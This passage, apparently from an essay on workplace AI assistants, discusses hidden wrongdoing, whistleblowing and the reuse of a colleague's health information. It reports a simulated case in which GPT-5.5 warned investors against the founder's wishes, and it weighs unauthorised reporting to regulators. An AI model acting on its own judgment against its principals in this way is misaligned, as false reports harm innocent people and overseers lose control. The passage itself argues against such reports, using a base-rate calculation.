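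But nobody can reasonably expect purpose limitation to hide a danger to the public. By staying silent, the assistant may also be helping to hide it. If the delivery is late because of the forged tests, for example, a letter that blames bad weather would help conceal them.

Telling the user is usually the best first step, because the user may know the background and can report the matter properly. But the user may be involved and could destroy the evidence. In that case, the assistant can still refuse to write the misleading letter and explain why.

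An assistant that reported the manager to a regulator might protect people whom nobody else would. GPT-5.5 did something similar in the simulated fraud by Lynch and colleagues, when it warned investors against the founder's wishes. The trouble is that serious wrongdoing is rare, so even an accurate assistant would make many false accusations. Suppose that one email thread in 10,000 shows serious fraud, and that the assistant detects 95% of these threads but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. The share of its reports that are correct would be

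0.95 / (0.95 + 0.005 × 9,999) ≈ 0.019

or about one in 54. These figures are invented, but a compliance officer could sort through such reports, whereas a regulator who received them from thousands of companies would soon stop reading. Someone could also forge a few emails to get an innocent person reported.

Anthropic's constitution accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could in principle be right once Claude has tried everything else. For now, it asks Claude to rule out unauthorised reports, because Claude's judgment isn't yet good enough and society has no arrangements for handling them. That seems right, but it makes an authorised channel within companies, such as the compliance team, more important, so that an assistant doesn't have to choose between confronting a possible culprit and doing nothing.

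An employee has more freedom. The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers protects workers who report certain breaches of EU law, if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. They may report within the organisation or go straight to the authorities, but the directive protects going public only in narrower circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. It covers people, not agents, and it is unclear how far it would help a user whose agent sent a report without being asked.

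### A reuse the data subject would welcome

Suppose the company announces that it will pay for taxis to hospital for staff in long-term treatment, and that applications close on Friday. The assistant sees the announcement while the colleague is away, and remembers her chemotherapy. Using that information to tell her about the offer would be a secondary use, since she mentioned her illness for a different reason, but she would almost certainly want to know.

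If the assistant stays silent, she may miss the offer. If it applies for her, it tells the benefits office about an illness she may have kept from them. If it writes to her directly, she might be disturbed to learn that a co-worker's software remembered her treatment. The best course is to suggest that the user forward her the announcement, because then nobody new learns of her illness and she decides whether to apply.

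Some welcome uses are too small to ask about. The assistant can keep client visits off her Thursdays without asking, because doing so follows closely from her request, reveals nothing and is easy to undo.

Almost any reuse of information can be mistaken for a kindness. A manager might leave the colleague off the largest project and sincerely say that she would be glad of the rest. The assistant could reason the same way and produce the staffing plan it should avoid. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI warns its models not to treat a prediction of what a user would eventually choose as a choice the user has already made. The colleague deserves at least as much caution, since she can't see the prediction or correct it.

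The law is rather strict with employers here, because they need a legal exception to use health data, and good intentions don't qualify as one. A friend acting privately has much more freedom.

German civil law has an older rule for people who look after someone else's affairs without being asked, such as a neighbour who deals with a burst pipe. The helper must act in that person's interest and follow her actual or presumed wishes. The helper must also tell her as soon as possible and wait for her decision unless delay would be dangerous. The taxi offer is open until Friday, so there is time to ask her.
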